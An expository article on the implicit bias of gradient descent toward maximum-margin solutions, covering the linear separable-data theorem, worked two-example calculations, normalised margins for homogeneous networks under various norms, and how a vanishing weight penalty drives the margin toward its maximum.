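# Implicit bias toward maximum-margin solutions in neural networks: the normalised margin and what it predicts about learned weights

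## What training still has to decide once every example is classified correctly

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Large networks have so many weights that many different settings fit the examples perfectly but give different outputs for inputs outside the training set. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) begin *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* by noting that such networks can also memorise random labels, so the ability to fit the data cannot explain why they usually do well on new data. The training procedure must therefore favour some perfect solutions over others. Researchers call this preference the procedure's implicit bias because it isn't written into the training objective.

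Among the weights that classify every training example correctly, gradient training may favour those with the largest normalised margin. The normalised margin is the amount by which the worst-classified training example is correct, relative to the size of the weights. This tendency has been proved for linear models, but the theorems for deep networks are weaker, and researchers dispute how much they explain about real weights.

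### Why the loss keeps falling

A classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The usual objective, the cross-entropy loss, turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function (exponentiate each logit, then divide by the sum) and takes minus the log of the correct class's probability. The margin of an example is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is right. With two classes, a single output is enough. The label $y$ is then +1 or −1, the margin $m$ is the label times the output, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$.

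Gradient descent lowers the total loss $\mathcal{L}$ in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and subtracts a multiple of it from the weights $\theta$. Theorists often let the step size shrink to zero, so that the weights move continuously according to $d\theta/dt = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. This limit, called gradient flow, makes some cases solvable by hand.

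Training data are separable when some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. Once training reaches such a setting, accuracy is 100% but the loss is still above zero. In a linear model, an example with margin 2 has a logistic loss of 0.127. Doubling all the weights doubles the margin to 4 and cuts the loss to 0.018, and doubling them again cuts it to about 0.0003. The predictions don't change, and the loss stays above zero for any finite weights.

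Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, turned this observation into a short proof for linear models, whose output is $w\cdot x$. First multiply each input by its label, so that a correct classification always means $w\cdot x_n>0$. Now take any vector $w_*$ that separates the data and form its inner product with the gradient:

$$w_*\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)=\sum_n \ell'(w\cdot x_n)\,(w_*\cdot x_n).$$

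The slope $\ell'$ of the loss is negative everywhere and $w_*\cdot x_n$ is positive for every example, so each term is negative and the sum is never zero. The gradient is therefore nonzero at every finite $w$. But gradient descent with small enough steps drives the gradient toward zero, which can happen only if the norm $\|w\|$ grows without bound.

Separable classification has no solution at finite weights, so the weights never settle, but their direction $w/\|w\|$ can, and the direction alone determines every prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, contrasts this with regression with squared error, where exact solutions exist at finite weights and one can ask which of them training reaches.

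The direction of the weights still changes after training has separated the examples, though the argument so far doesn't show that it must. If training kept the first separating direction it found and only scaled up the weights without limit, the loss would still go to zero.

### The linear theorem

The hard-margin support vector machine is a classical method that predates deep learning. Among all the lines (in higher dimensions, hyperplanes) that separate two classes, it picks the one farthest from the nearest training example. As an optimisation problem it reads

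$$\hat w=\arg\min_w \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot x_n\ge 1\ \text{for all } n.$$

Finding the shortest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 is equivalent to fixing their length and maximising the smallest margin. The examples with the smallest margin are the support vectors.

Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on separable data, with no penalty on the weights at all, produces

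$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than $\log\log t$ in the exceptional ones. Dividing by the norm removes the remainder in the limit, so the direction of $w(t)$ converges to that of $\hat w$. The starting point drops out. So does the step size, provided it is small enough for the loss to fall steadily. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes the contrast with losses that have a finite minimum, such as squared error, where the solution does depend on the starting point.

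The reason is the exponential tail of the loss. For large margins $\log(1+e^{-m})$ is almost exactly $e^{-m}$, so the negative gradient is close to $\sum_n e^{-w\cdot x_n}x_n$. Each example moves the weights along its own $x_n$, by an amount that decays exponentially with its margin. If two examples have normalised margins of 1 and 2 and the weights have norm 10, their actual margins are 10 and 20, and the example with the smaller margin contributes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much weight to the sum. This ratio grows with the norm, until only the support vectors contribute noticeably. The weights accumulate these contributions, so their direction becomes a non-negative combination of support vectors. This, together with every other example having a larger margin, is the optimality condition of the support vector machine.

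That sketch assumes that the direction converges, which the full proof has to establish. The tail of the loss is essential. Soudry and colleagues report follow-up work in which training on losses with polynomial tails fails to reach the maximum-margin direction. They also prove a version for several classes with cross-entropy loss, where a multi-class support vector machine replaces the two-class one. The theorem still holds with an intercept $b$ if it is treated as an extra weight on a constant input of 1, but the corresponding maximum-margin problem then penalises $b^2$ along with $\|w\|^2$, whereas the textbook support vector machine does not penalise $b$.

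### Two examples, worked in full

Take the inputs (2,0) with label +1 and (0,−1) with label −1. Multiplied by their labels they are (2,0) and (0,1). With the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, the total loss is $e^{-2w_1}+e^{-w_2}$, and gradient flow splits into two separate equations:

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=2e^{-2w_1},\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=e^{-w_2}.$$

Starting from zero, the solutions are

$$w_1=\tfrac12\log(1+4t),\qquad w_2=\log(1+t).$$

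Both weights are positive from the start, so the model classifies both examples correctly throughout training.

At the start both examples have the same loss, but the first contributes more to the gradient because it is longer, so the weights initially move in direction (2,1). The margin of the first example, $2w_1=\log(1+4t)$, grows faster at first, and its contribution to the gradient shrinks. After $t=1/2$ the second example contributes more. The two weights are equal at $t=2$, and their direction continues to turn toward (1,2). This is the direction of the support vector machine's solution $\hat w=(\tfrac12,1)$, which gives both examples a margin of exactly 1.

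The second example always has the smaller margin, so the normalised margin is $w_2/\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$.

| Time $t$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Total loss | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 2 | 0.447 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 4.62 | 0.012 | 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.60 | 13.82 | 0.00000125 | 0.88 |
| limit | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | 0.894 |

Between $t=100$ and $t=1{,}000,000$ the loss falls by a factor of about 10,000, but the normalised margin rises by only 0.04. For large $t$ the weights are close to $(\tfrac12,1)\log t+(0.69,\,0)$. The constant (0.69, 0) is left over from the early phase, when the longer example dominated. Its share of the weight vector shrinks only as the vector's length grows, like $\log t$, so halving the remaining gap to the limit requires squaring the training time. Getting within 0.001 of the limit would take $t$ of about $10^{108}$.

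Adding a third example at (3,3) would change none of the limits. Its margin under $\hat w$ is 4.5, so once the weights resemble $\hat w\log t$, its contribution to the gradient shrinks like $t^{-4.5}$, and the total over all remaining time is finite. The support vectors' contributions shrink like $1/t$, so their total grows without bound, like $\log t$.

Soudry and colleagues show that these rates are general, with the loss falling like $1/t$ and the distance to the maximum margin falling only like $1/\log t$. In practice, training therefore moves toward the maximum margin but never reaches it. Numerical precision also limits training. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) traces floating-point errors in the softmax to the combination of very low losses and large logits, and long training after a perfect fit produces both.

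### What the drift does to predictions

As the norm grows, the loss on a validation set, the held-out examples used to monitor training, can rise even while the number of validation errors falls, which can mislead anyone monitoring the loss. If the limiting direction misclassifies a validation example, that example's margin is negative and its magnitude grows like $\log t$, so its loss does too.

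Soudry and colleagues saw this in a convolutional network trained without a weight penalty on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between passes 2,000 and 4,000 through the data, the training error was 0%, the training loss fell from 0.0001 to 0.00003, and the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 25.9 to 27.5. Validation loss rose from 1.01 to 1.18, while validation error barely changed, from 8.92% to 8.9%. Validation error had improved more between passes 50 and 400, from 12.4% to 9.1%, before the training error reached zero. The run therefore clearly shows the norm growing but gives little evidence that very late training is beneficial.

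Even in the linear case a larger margin need not mean better predictions. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied data with noisy labels and more dimensions than examples, so that the training set is separable although the underlying classes overlap. Run to the limit, gradient descent becomes ever more confident about labels that are partly chance, and its expected loss on new data goes to infinity. Stopped at the right moment, it gives probabilities that approach the true ones. For a broad class of these problems, early stopping reaches a near-optimal error rate with polynomially many examples, where any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many. (The right moment, in the proof, depends on knowing the true weights.)

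Gradient descent can reach the maximum-margin direction with larger steps than the original proof allowed. Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, showed that with the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ any constant step size leads to this direction, even if the loss oscillates on the way. With the exponential loss, large steps can diverge. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, simulated three examples in three dimensions and found that the loss still oscillated after the model had classified all three correctly, with two of them alternately dominating the updates. They proved that for a fixed number of examples $n$ in $d$ dimensions, and a small enough margin, the longest possible unstable phase grows only as the logarithm of the step size raised to the power $n-2$ or $d-2$, whichever is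 smaller.

### Which networks scale like a linear model

The linear argument leans on one property of the model: multiplying the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c$. Many networks have a version of it. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, call a network $\Phi$ homogeneous of order $L$ if

$$\Phi(c\theta;x)=c^L\,\Phi(\theta;x)\quad\text{for every } c>0,$$

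for all weights $\theta$ and inputs $x$. A linear model has order 1.

A network of $L$ layers with ReLU activations and no bias terms (the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums) has order $L$, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a positive $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and the first layer's outputs grow by a factor of $c$. The second layer applies weights that are $c$ times larger to inputs that are $c$ times larger, so its outputs grow by $c^2$, and each further layer adds another factor of $c$. For example, doubling every weight of a three-layer network multiplies its logits by eight without changing its predictions. Convolutional layers behave the same way. Once any of these networks classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its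 weights can still lower the loss, so a fair comparison between two settings of the weights has to remove the scale first. For order $L$, this means dividing the margin by the $L$th power of the weights' norm.

Several common components break the property:

- A bias in the first layer does no harm, since it scales along with the weights beside it. A bias in a later layer passes through fewer layers on its way to the output and picks up fewer factors of $c$.
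- A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, mixes paths of different lengths and so different powers of $c$.
- Smooth activations such as GELU, SiLU and Softplus bend near zero, so they do not scale exactly.
- Normalisation layers rescale their inputs to a standard size and cancel any change of scale in the weights just before them. Softmax attention, the core of the transformer networks behind language models, also has outputs that stay bounded as its scores grow.

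In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended margin results to "near-homogeneous" networks, whose departure from exact scaling grows more slowly than their output. This definition covers networks with biases, residual connections and smooth activations, but not those with normalisation layers or softmax attention.

Soudry and colleagues pointed out that if training changes only one layer, and after some time no ReLU switches between on and off for any training example, the output is linear in that layer's weights. If the loss then goes to zero, the theorem still applies, with the fixed layers supplying the inputs. Ordinary training changes all the layers together, so the margins depend on products of weights from different layers. The set of weights with every margin at least 1 is then no longer convex, and the argument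 for a single best direction no longer holds. This leaves open which optimisation problem replaces the support vector machine, and how close gradient training comes to solving it.

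## How the normalised margin is defined and computed

To write down the problem that replaces the support vector machine, one first needs a margin that makes sense for a whole network. In symbols, the two-class margin of training example $n$ is

$$m_n(\theta)=y_n\,\Phi(\theta;x_n).$$

With several classes, where $\Phi_j$ is the logit of class $j$, it is

$$m_n(\theta)=\Phi_{y_n}(\theta;x_n)-\max_{j\neq y_n}\Phi_j(\theta;x_n).$$

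If a photograph of a cat gets logits of 3.1 for cat, 2.4 for dog and −1.0 for ship, its margin is 3.1 − 2.4 = 0.7. The ship logit doesn't affect the margin as long as it stays below the dog logit. Adding the same constant to all three logits changes neither the margin nor the softmax probabilities. With $k$ classes, the cross-entropy loss of an example with margin $m$ lies between $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and $\log(1+(k-1)e^{-m})$, so a large margin determines the loss to within a factor of about $k-1$.

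The margin of the dataset is the smallest margin over all training examples, $m_{\min}(\theta)=\min_n m_n(\theta)$. It is positive exactly when the network classifies every training example correctly. If 49,999 images have a margin of 10 and one has a margin of 0.1, the dataset margin is 0.1. That image may well be mislabelled, and the network had to memorise it.

### Removing the scale

Multiplying the weights of a homogeneous network by $c$ multiplies every margin by $c^L$, so scaling can turn any positive dataset margin into any other positive number. The raw margin therefore has no maximum and cannot be used to compare how well two networks separate the data.

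Lyu and Li therefore evaluate the margin after rescaling the weights to length one:

$$\bar\gamma(\theta)=m_{\min}\!\left(\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right)=\frac{m_{\min}(\theta)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

The second equality uses homogeneity. The exponent can change which network has the larger normalised margin. Suppose that one three-layer network has a dataset margin of 5 and a weight norm of 10, and another has a margin of 0.5 and a norm of 4. Dividing by the cube of the norm gives normalised margins of 0.005 and about 0.008, so the network with the smaller raw margin has the larger normalised margin. Dividing by the norm itself would give 0.5 and 0.125 and reverse the ranking.

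The minimum is awkward in proofs because the worst example can change during training. The smoothed margin replaces it with minus the log of the total loss. For the exponential loss and $N$ training examples,

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta)=\frac{-\log\sum_n e^{-m_n(\theta)}}{\|\theta\|^L},\qquad \bar\gamma-\frac{\log N}{\|\theta\|^L}\le\tilde\gamma\le\bar\gamma.$$

The bounds hold because the sum is at least its largest term, $e^{-m_{\min}}$, and at most $N$ times that term. As the norm grows, the two margins converge. In the two-example linear problem above, the smoothed margin is 0.80 and the exact margin is 0.84 at $t=100$. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$, they are 0.86 and 0.88.

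### The equivalent search for the shortest weights

Maximising the normalised margin has the same solutions, up to scale, as

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad m_n(\theta)\ge 1\ \text{for all } n.$$

For a linear model this is the support vector machine. Lyu and Li prove the equivalence for any order $L$ by treating one direction at a time. Take weights $u$ of length one with a dataset margin $\gamma>0$. Stretching them by a factor $\alpha$ gives a dataset margin of $\alpha^L\gamma$, which reaches 1 when $\alpha=\gamma^{-1/L}$. The shortest acceptable weights in this direction therefore cost $\tfrac12\gamma^{-2/L}$. This cost falls as $\gamma$ rises, so the cheapest direction is the one with the largest normalised margin $\gamma^*$, and the minimum is

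$$\tfrac12(\gamma^*)^{-2/L}.$$

Directions whose dataset margin is zero or negative never satisfy the constraints, however far one stretches them.

The linear example agrees with the formula. Half the squared norm of its solution $\hat w=(\tfrac12,1)$ is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac54=0.625$, and its normalised margin of $2/\sqrt5$ gives the same value, $\tfrac12(2/\sqrt5)^{-2}=0.625$. The threshold of 1 is a convention. In a three-layer network, requiring margins of at least 8 instead doubles the weights of the solution without changing their direction.

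Doubling the normalised margin reduces the weight norm needed to reach a margin of 1 by 29% when $L=2$, but by only 4% when $L=16$. Deep networks scaled to a margin of 1 can therefore have nearly equal norms but very different normalised margins. Depth also amplifies errors in the norm. At $L=16$, a norm that is 1% too high lowers the computed normalised margin by about 15%.

The proof does not require the Euclidean norm. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) states the same minimum-norm problem for an arbitrary norm. The solution depends on the norm, and the choice matters because different optimisers favour large margins under different norms.

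### What changes with the norm

Suppose a single ReLU neuron computes $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$ and has margin $m$ on an example with label +1 when $a=1$ and $\|w\|=1$. If the output weight $a$ is 4 and $w$ still has norm 1, the raw margin is $4m$ and the squared norm of all the weights is $16+1=17$, so the L2-normalised margin is $4m/17$. Halving $a$ and doubling $w$ leaves the function and the raw margin unchanged, but the squared norm falls to $4+4=8$ and the normalised margin rises to $4m/8$.

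One can instead divide by the product of the layers' norms. This gives $4m/(4\times1)=m$ for the lopsided weights and $4m/(2\times2)=m$ for the balanced ones. Banburski, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Theory III*, use this version. They write a ReLU network as $\rho f(V;x)$, where $\rho$ is the product of the layers' norms and $V$ holds the weights after each layer has been rescaled to norm one. Lyu and Li give a more general form for networks whose weights fall into groups $w_1,\dots,w_r$, with order $k_i$ in group $i$:

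$$\frac{m_{\min}(\theta)}{\prod_i\|w_i\|^{k_i}}.$$

The L2 and product versions are closely related. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives $\|\theta\|^L\ge L^{L/2}\prod_k\|W_k\|$ for a network with layers $W_1,\dots,W_L$, with equality only when all the layers have the same norm. Since rescaling can balance the layers without changing the function, the largest L2-normalised margin is exactly $L^{-L/2}$ times the largest product-normalised one. Both versions therefore pick out the same best functions, but the L2 version also requires balanced weights. (Balance also follows from the first-order conditions for a maximum.)

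The product of layer norms isn't strictly a norm, since it is zero whenever a single layer is zero, and this matters for the minimum-norm problem. Banburski and colleagues state a layer-by-layer equivalent that minimises $\tfrac12\|W_k\|^2$ for every $k$ while keeping all margins at least 1. Taken literally, this gives each layer its own objective, and one layer can always shrink while another grows to compensate. Summing the squared norms gives a single objective and recovers the L2 problem.

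The table extends the example to other norms, with the input weights in direction (0.6, 0.8). All entries are multiples of $m$.

| Divisor | Output weight 4, input norm 1 | Both norms 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of all weights, squared | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Product of layer norms | 1 | 1 |
| Largest layer spectral norm, squared | 0.25 | 1 |
| Largest absolute weight, squared | 0.25 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute weights, squared | 0.14 | 0.17 |

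Equal layer norms don't always maximise the normalised margin. When the divisor is the largest absolute weight, the margin is largest when the two layers' largest weights are equal. Here that means an output weight of 1.79 and an input norm of 2.24, which give a margin of $1.25m$.

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The 100-by-100 identity matrix has an L2 norm of 10 but a spectral norm of 1, because passing on many directions at full strength requires no larger a spectral norm than passing on one. Tsilivis and colleagues apply the spectral norm to a two-layer network whose second layer stays fixed. Only the first layer is trained, so they divide the margin by the first power of that layer's spectral norm. For networks that train every layer, they also cover the modular norm, which assigns a norm to each layer and takes the largest of the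 results. The table uses the modular norm with a spectral norm for each layer.

Normalising by the largest absolute weight lets every other weight grow to the same size without increasing the divisor, whereas every nonzero weight adds to the sum of absolute weights, so normalising by the sum favours weights that are mostly zero. Tsilivis and colleagues call the version with the largest absolute weight the "ℓ1 margin" and the version with the sum the "ℓ∞ margin", which they acknowledge reverses the established terminology. They name each after the way it measures changes in the input. In a linear model, dividing $w\cdot x$ by the largest absolute weight gives the distance to the decision boundary, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates.

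The L(a,b) norm treats a network with one hidden layer as a list of neurons. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, collect the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron $i$ into one vector $\omega_i$ and define

$$\|\theta\|_{a,b}=\Big(\sum_i\|\omega_i\|_a^{\,b}\Big)^{1/b}.$$

With $a=b=2$ this is the ordinary L2 norm. The exponent $b$ determines whether spreading a computation over several neurons increases the norm. Suppose that scaling one neuron's weights by $c$ multiplies its contribution by $c^\nu$. Replacing that neuron with $k$ copies, each with weights scaled by $k^{-1/\nu}$, leaves the function unchanged. The L2 norm also stays the same for ReLU neurons, where $\nu=2$, but it grows by a factor of $k^{1/6}$ for neurons that square their input, where $\nu=3$. Splitting one squaring neuron into 64 copies doubles the L2 norm and cuts the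 L2-normalised margin to an eighth, but leaves the L(2,3) norm unchanged. Morwani and colleagues rely on this invariance, because their lemma for assembling a maximum-margin network out of the best single neurons requires $b=\nu$.

### Distance to the decision boundary

The normalised margin depends on the weights themselves, whereas the distance from an input to the decision boundary (the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the prediction) depends only on the function the weights compute. In a linear model without an intercept, both equal $w\cdot x/\|w\|$ for a correctly classified input with label +1.

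In deeper networks, the normalised margin can differ from the distance to the decision boundary. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so it classifies the inputs 1 and −1 by their sign, and both lie at distance 1 from the boundary at zero. It uses four weights of size 1, so the squared norm is 4 and the normalised margin is 1/4. Adding two more neurons that both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with output weights of +1 and −1, leaves the function and the distances unchanged because the two neurons cancel. But it doubles the squared norm to 8, which reduces the normalised margin to 1/8.

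Computing the exact distance is intractable for deep networks in general, as *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) and *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) both point out. A Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound. A function is $\beta$-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance $d$ changes its output by at most $\beta d$. Suppose the margin, viewed as a function of the input, is $\beta$-Lipschitz. At the nearest boundary point $x'$ the margin is zero, so

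$$m(x)=m(x)-m(x')\le\beta\,\|x-x'\|,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \|x-x'\|\ge\frac{m(x)}{\beta}.$$

Scaling the weights by $c$ multiplies both $m$ and $\beta$ by $c^L$, so there is no need to normalise the bound separately. Lyu and Li state it for weights of length one, in which case $m$ is the example's normalised margin.

For a fully connected ReLU network with one output, $\beta$ is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is at most the product of their L2 norms. The product-normalised margin is therefore a lower bound on the distance. The L2-normalised margin is also a lower bound, but it is smaller by a factor of at least $L^{L/2}$. In the four-weight example, these bounds are 1/2 and 1/4, and the true distance is 1. Adding the cancelling neurons lowers the bounds to 1/4 and 1/8. The boundary can therefore be far away even when the normalised margin is small, and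 a large normalised margin guarantees distance only if $\beta$ is bounded.

With several classes, *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) shows that the prediction stays the same within a radius of $m/(\sqrt2\,\beta)$ around the input, where $\beta$ is now the Lipschitz constant of the full logit vector. The $\sqrt2$ appears because lowering one logit and raising another by the same $\delta$ narrows the gap between them by $2\delta$ but moves the logit vector by only $\sqrt2\,\delta$.

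*Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) proves a sharper bound by treating each rival class separately. If everything before the last layer is 1-Lipschitz, the distance to the boundary between the highest-logit class and class $i$ is at least the gap between their logits divided by the distance between their weight vectors in the last layer. The final bound is the smallest of these ratios, which need not come from the class with the second-highest logit. For example, a gap of 2 with a divisor of 2 gives a bound of 1, while a gap of 3 with a divisor of 6 gives 0.5.

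Two other quantities have similar names. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* measures distance to the boundary in feature space, the space of activations that enter the last layer, and uses it as a proxy for distance in input space. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* also estimates distances to the boundary at hidden layers. Multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant changes such a distance but not the function, so the paper divides the distance by the total variation, a measure of how widely the activations spread. It calls the result a normalised margin, although the formula contains no weight norm.

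### Biases, normalisation layers and different architectures

If a network has a bias after the first layer, its normalised margin depends on the scale of the parameters, which normalisation was meant to remove. For example, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-0.5$ has two weights of 1 and an output bias of −0.5. Scaling all three parameters by $c$ gives a margin of $c^2-0.5c$ on the input 1 with label +1. At $c=1$ the margin is 0.5 and the squared norm is 2.25, so their ratio is 0.22. Rescaling the parameters to length one and then computing the margin gives 0.11, so the two expressions in the definition no longer agree. As $c$ grows, the ratio approaches 0.44, even though the direction of the parameters stays the same. At $c=0.4$ the margin is negative and the network misclassifies the input.

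Skip connections and mixtures of networks of different depths can also make a model non-homogeneous. For such models, Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues (2019), in *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models*, fix the parameter norm $\rho$ and define the best margin as the maximum of $m_{\min}(\rho\theta)$ over all $\theta$ of length one. In a homogeneous network, the same directions attain this maximum at every $\rho$, but in other networks they can change as $\rho$ grows. "The maximum-margin direction" is then defined only at a stated norm or in a limit.

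Lyu and Li also computed margins for convolutional networks with biases. They divided by the product of the layers' norms, leaving out every bias beyond the first layer. The ratio rose during training, and they left the explanation as an open problem. In the toy network above, their formula gives $1-0.5/c$, which rises from 0.5 at $c=1$ to 0.95 at $c=10$ through scaling alone, so part of such a rise may reflect only growing weights. A first-layer bias avoids this problem, but its share of the norm depends on the size of the constant input attached to it. With a constant of 10 instead of 1, the same bias needs a weight only a tenth as large.

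Normalisation layers cause a different failure. They cancel any change of scale in the weights just before them, so shrinking those weights lowers the divisor without changing the unnormalised margin. Halving the weights in ten such layers multiplies the product-normalised margin by 1,024, even though the network computes the same function. Weight decay shrinks these weights during ordinary training, so a measured rise in the normalised margin can again be an artefact. The network has order 0 in these weights, so the natural fix is to set their exponent to $k_i=0$ in the grouped formula, which removes them from the divisor. However, the shifts that normalisation layers usually learn still act as biases.

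Even without biases or normalisation layers, normalised margins from different architectures or datasets are hard to compare. Storing pixel values as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies the margin of a bias-free network by 255. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at many positions in the image, but each weight is included in the norm only once. A fully connected layer computing the same function would need a separate copy of the weights for each position and would have a larger norm.

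Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove in *Regularization Matters* that widening the hidden layers never lowers the largest attainable normalised margin, because a wider network can copy a narrower one and set its extra weights to zero, which gives the same function with the same norm.

Adding layers tends to lower the normalised margin, as Wei and colleagues note, because the same total norm is divided among more layers. For a fully connected ReLU network with $L$ layers, one output and inputs of length at most 1, the L2-normalised margin cannot exceed $L^{-L/2}$. This ceiling is 1/2 for two layers, 1/16 for four and 1/4,096 for eight. Most of the drop comes from scaling. The main term in Wei and colleagues' bound on the test error of the maximum-margin network is proportional to $1/(\gamma^*L^{(L-1)/2}\sqrt N)$, which multiplies the margin $\gamma^*$ by a factor that grows with depth. Between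 two layers and eight, the ceiling on the margin falls by a factor of 2,048, but the ceiling on the rescaled margin $\gamma^*L^{(L-1)/2}$ only halves.

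## How a small weight penalty favours the largest margin

The error bound of Wei and colleagues applies to the maximum-margin network, so it matters whether training has any reason to find that network. The same work, first posted in 2018, gives one reason. Add a weight penalty to the average loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_n\ell_n(\theta)+\lambda\|\theta\|^r.$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the cross-entropy loss of example $n$, and $\lambda$ and $r$ are positive numbers. The usual choice is the L2 norm with $r=2$. Unlike the loss alone, the sum of the loss and the penalty has a minimum at finite weights. Beyond a certain norm, the penalty alone exceeds the loss at zero weights, so we only need to search a closed ball, where a continuous function always attains its minimum.

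Let $\theta_\lambda$ be a global minimiser, $\gamma_\lambda$ its normalised margin and $\gamma^*$ the largest normalised margin that the architecture allows. Wei and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 covers any network that is homogeneous and continuous in its weights. If $\gamma^*>0$, then

$$\gamma_\lambda\to\gamma^*\quad\text{as}\quad\lambda\to0.$$

The theorem holds for any depth, width and norm, as long as the penalty and the normalised margin use the same norm. The multi-class version has the same form. The global minimisers form the regularisation path as $\lambda$ shrinks, so the theorem gives the margin that this path approaches.

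Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, had proved the linear case. They showed that a loss leads to the maximum margin if shrinking the margin by a fixed percentage multiplies the loss by a factor that grows without limit as the margin grows. The exponential loss meets this condition, since cutting a margin $m$ by 1% multiplies $e^{-m}$ by $e^{0.01m}$, and so does the logistic loss, which has the same tail. The loss $1/m$ does not meet it, because the same cut always multiplies the loss by 1/0.99. In *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* (2004), they showed that boosting, which builds a classifier by adding up simple rules, approximately minimises its loss under a limit on the sum of the absolute coefficients, and that relaxing this limit leads to the maximum margin for that norm.

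### The argument step by step

At large norms, the worst-classified example dominates the loss, which behaves roughly like $e^{-\gamma\|\theta\|^L}$ for a direction with normalised margin $\gamma$. Reaching a loss of 0.0001 requires $\gamma\|\theta\|^L$ to be about 9.2. In a network of order $L=2$, this means a squared norm of 18.4 for a direction with margin 0.5 and 23.0 for one with margin 0.4, so the direction with the larger margin reaches the same loss with a smaller weight penalty.

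The proof first shows that the norm of $\theta_\lambda$ grows without bound as $\lambda$ shrinks. Suppose it stayed below some constant. Then the logits would be bounded, and the loss would stay above some $D>0$. Now take the maximum-margin direction $\theta^*$, of length one, and stretch it to norm $\lambda^{-1/(r+1)}$. Its margins go to infinity, so its loss goes to zero. Its penalty is $\lambda^{1/(r+1)}$, which also goes to zero. For small enough $\lambda$ the stretched weights would have a penalised loss below $D$, which contradicts the choice of $\theta_\lambda$ as the minimiser. (The norm also never shrinks along the way. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) derives this in a few lines from the fact that each minimiser is at least as good as the other at its own $\lambda$.)

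Next, stretch $\theta^*$ to the same norm as the minimiser, $R=\|\theta_\lambda\|$. The two penalties are then equal, so the minimiser's loss can't be higher than that of the stretched $\theta^*$. With $k$ classes this gives

$$\frac1N\log\!\big(1+e^{-R^L\gamma_\lambda}\big)\le\log\!\big(1+(k-1)e^{-R^L\gamma^*}\big).$$

The left side counts only the minimiser's worst example, which makes it an underestimate of the loss. The right side is an overestimate, because it treats every example as if it had the smallest margin and every wrong class as if it had the second-highest logit. For large $R$, $\log(1+x)$ is close to $x$, and taking logs leaves approximately

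$$\gamma^*-\gamma_\lambda\le\frac{\log\big(N(k-1)\big)}{R^L}.$$

Since $R$ goes to infinity, the gap closes.

Several directions can share the largest margin. Nacson and colleagues studied a variant of the regularisation path that minimises the loss at a fixed norm and then lets the norm grow. For homogeneous networks, they proved that every limit of this path maximises the smallest margin and, among weights that tie, the second-smallest margin, and so on through the dataset.

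For small $\lambda$, the lowest penalised loss along a direction with margin $\gamma$ is roughly $\lambda(\log(1/\lambda)/\gamma)^{r/L}$. The preference for large margins weakens with depth because a larger margin only slightly reduces the weight norm a deep network needs.

### Approximate minimisers

Nobody can expect to minimise a deep network's penalised loss exactly, so Wei and colleagues also treat weights $\theta'$ whose penalised loss is at most $\alpha$ times the minimum, with $\alpha$ no larger than 2. Their Theorem C.2 sets $\lambda$ to a particular small value and guarantees that the normalised margin $\gamma'$ of these weights satisfies

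$$\gamma'\ge\frac{\gamma^*}{10\,\alpha^{L/r}}.$$

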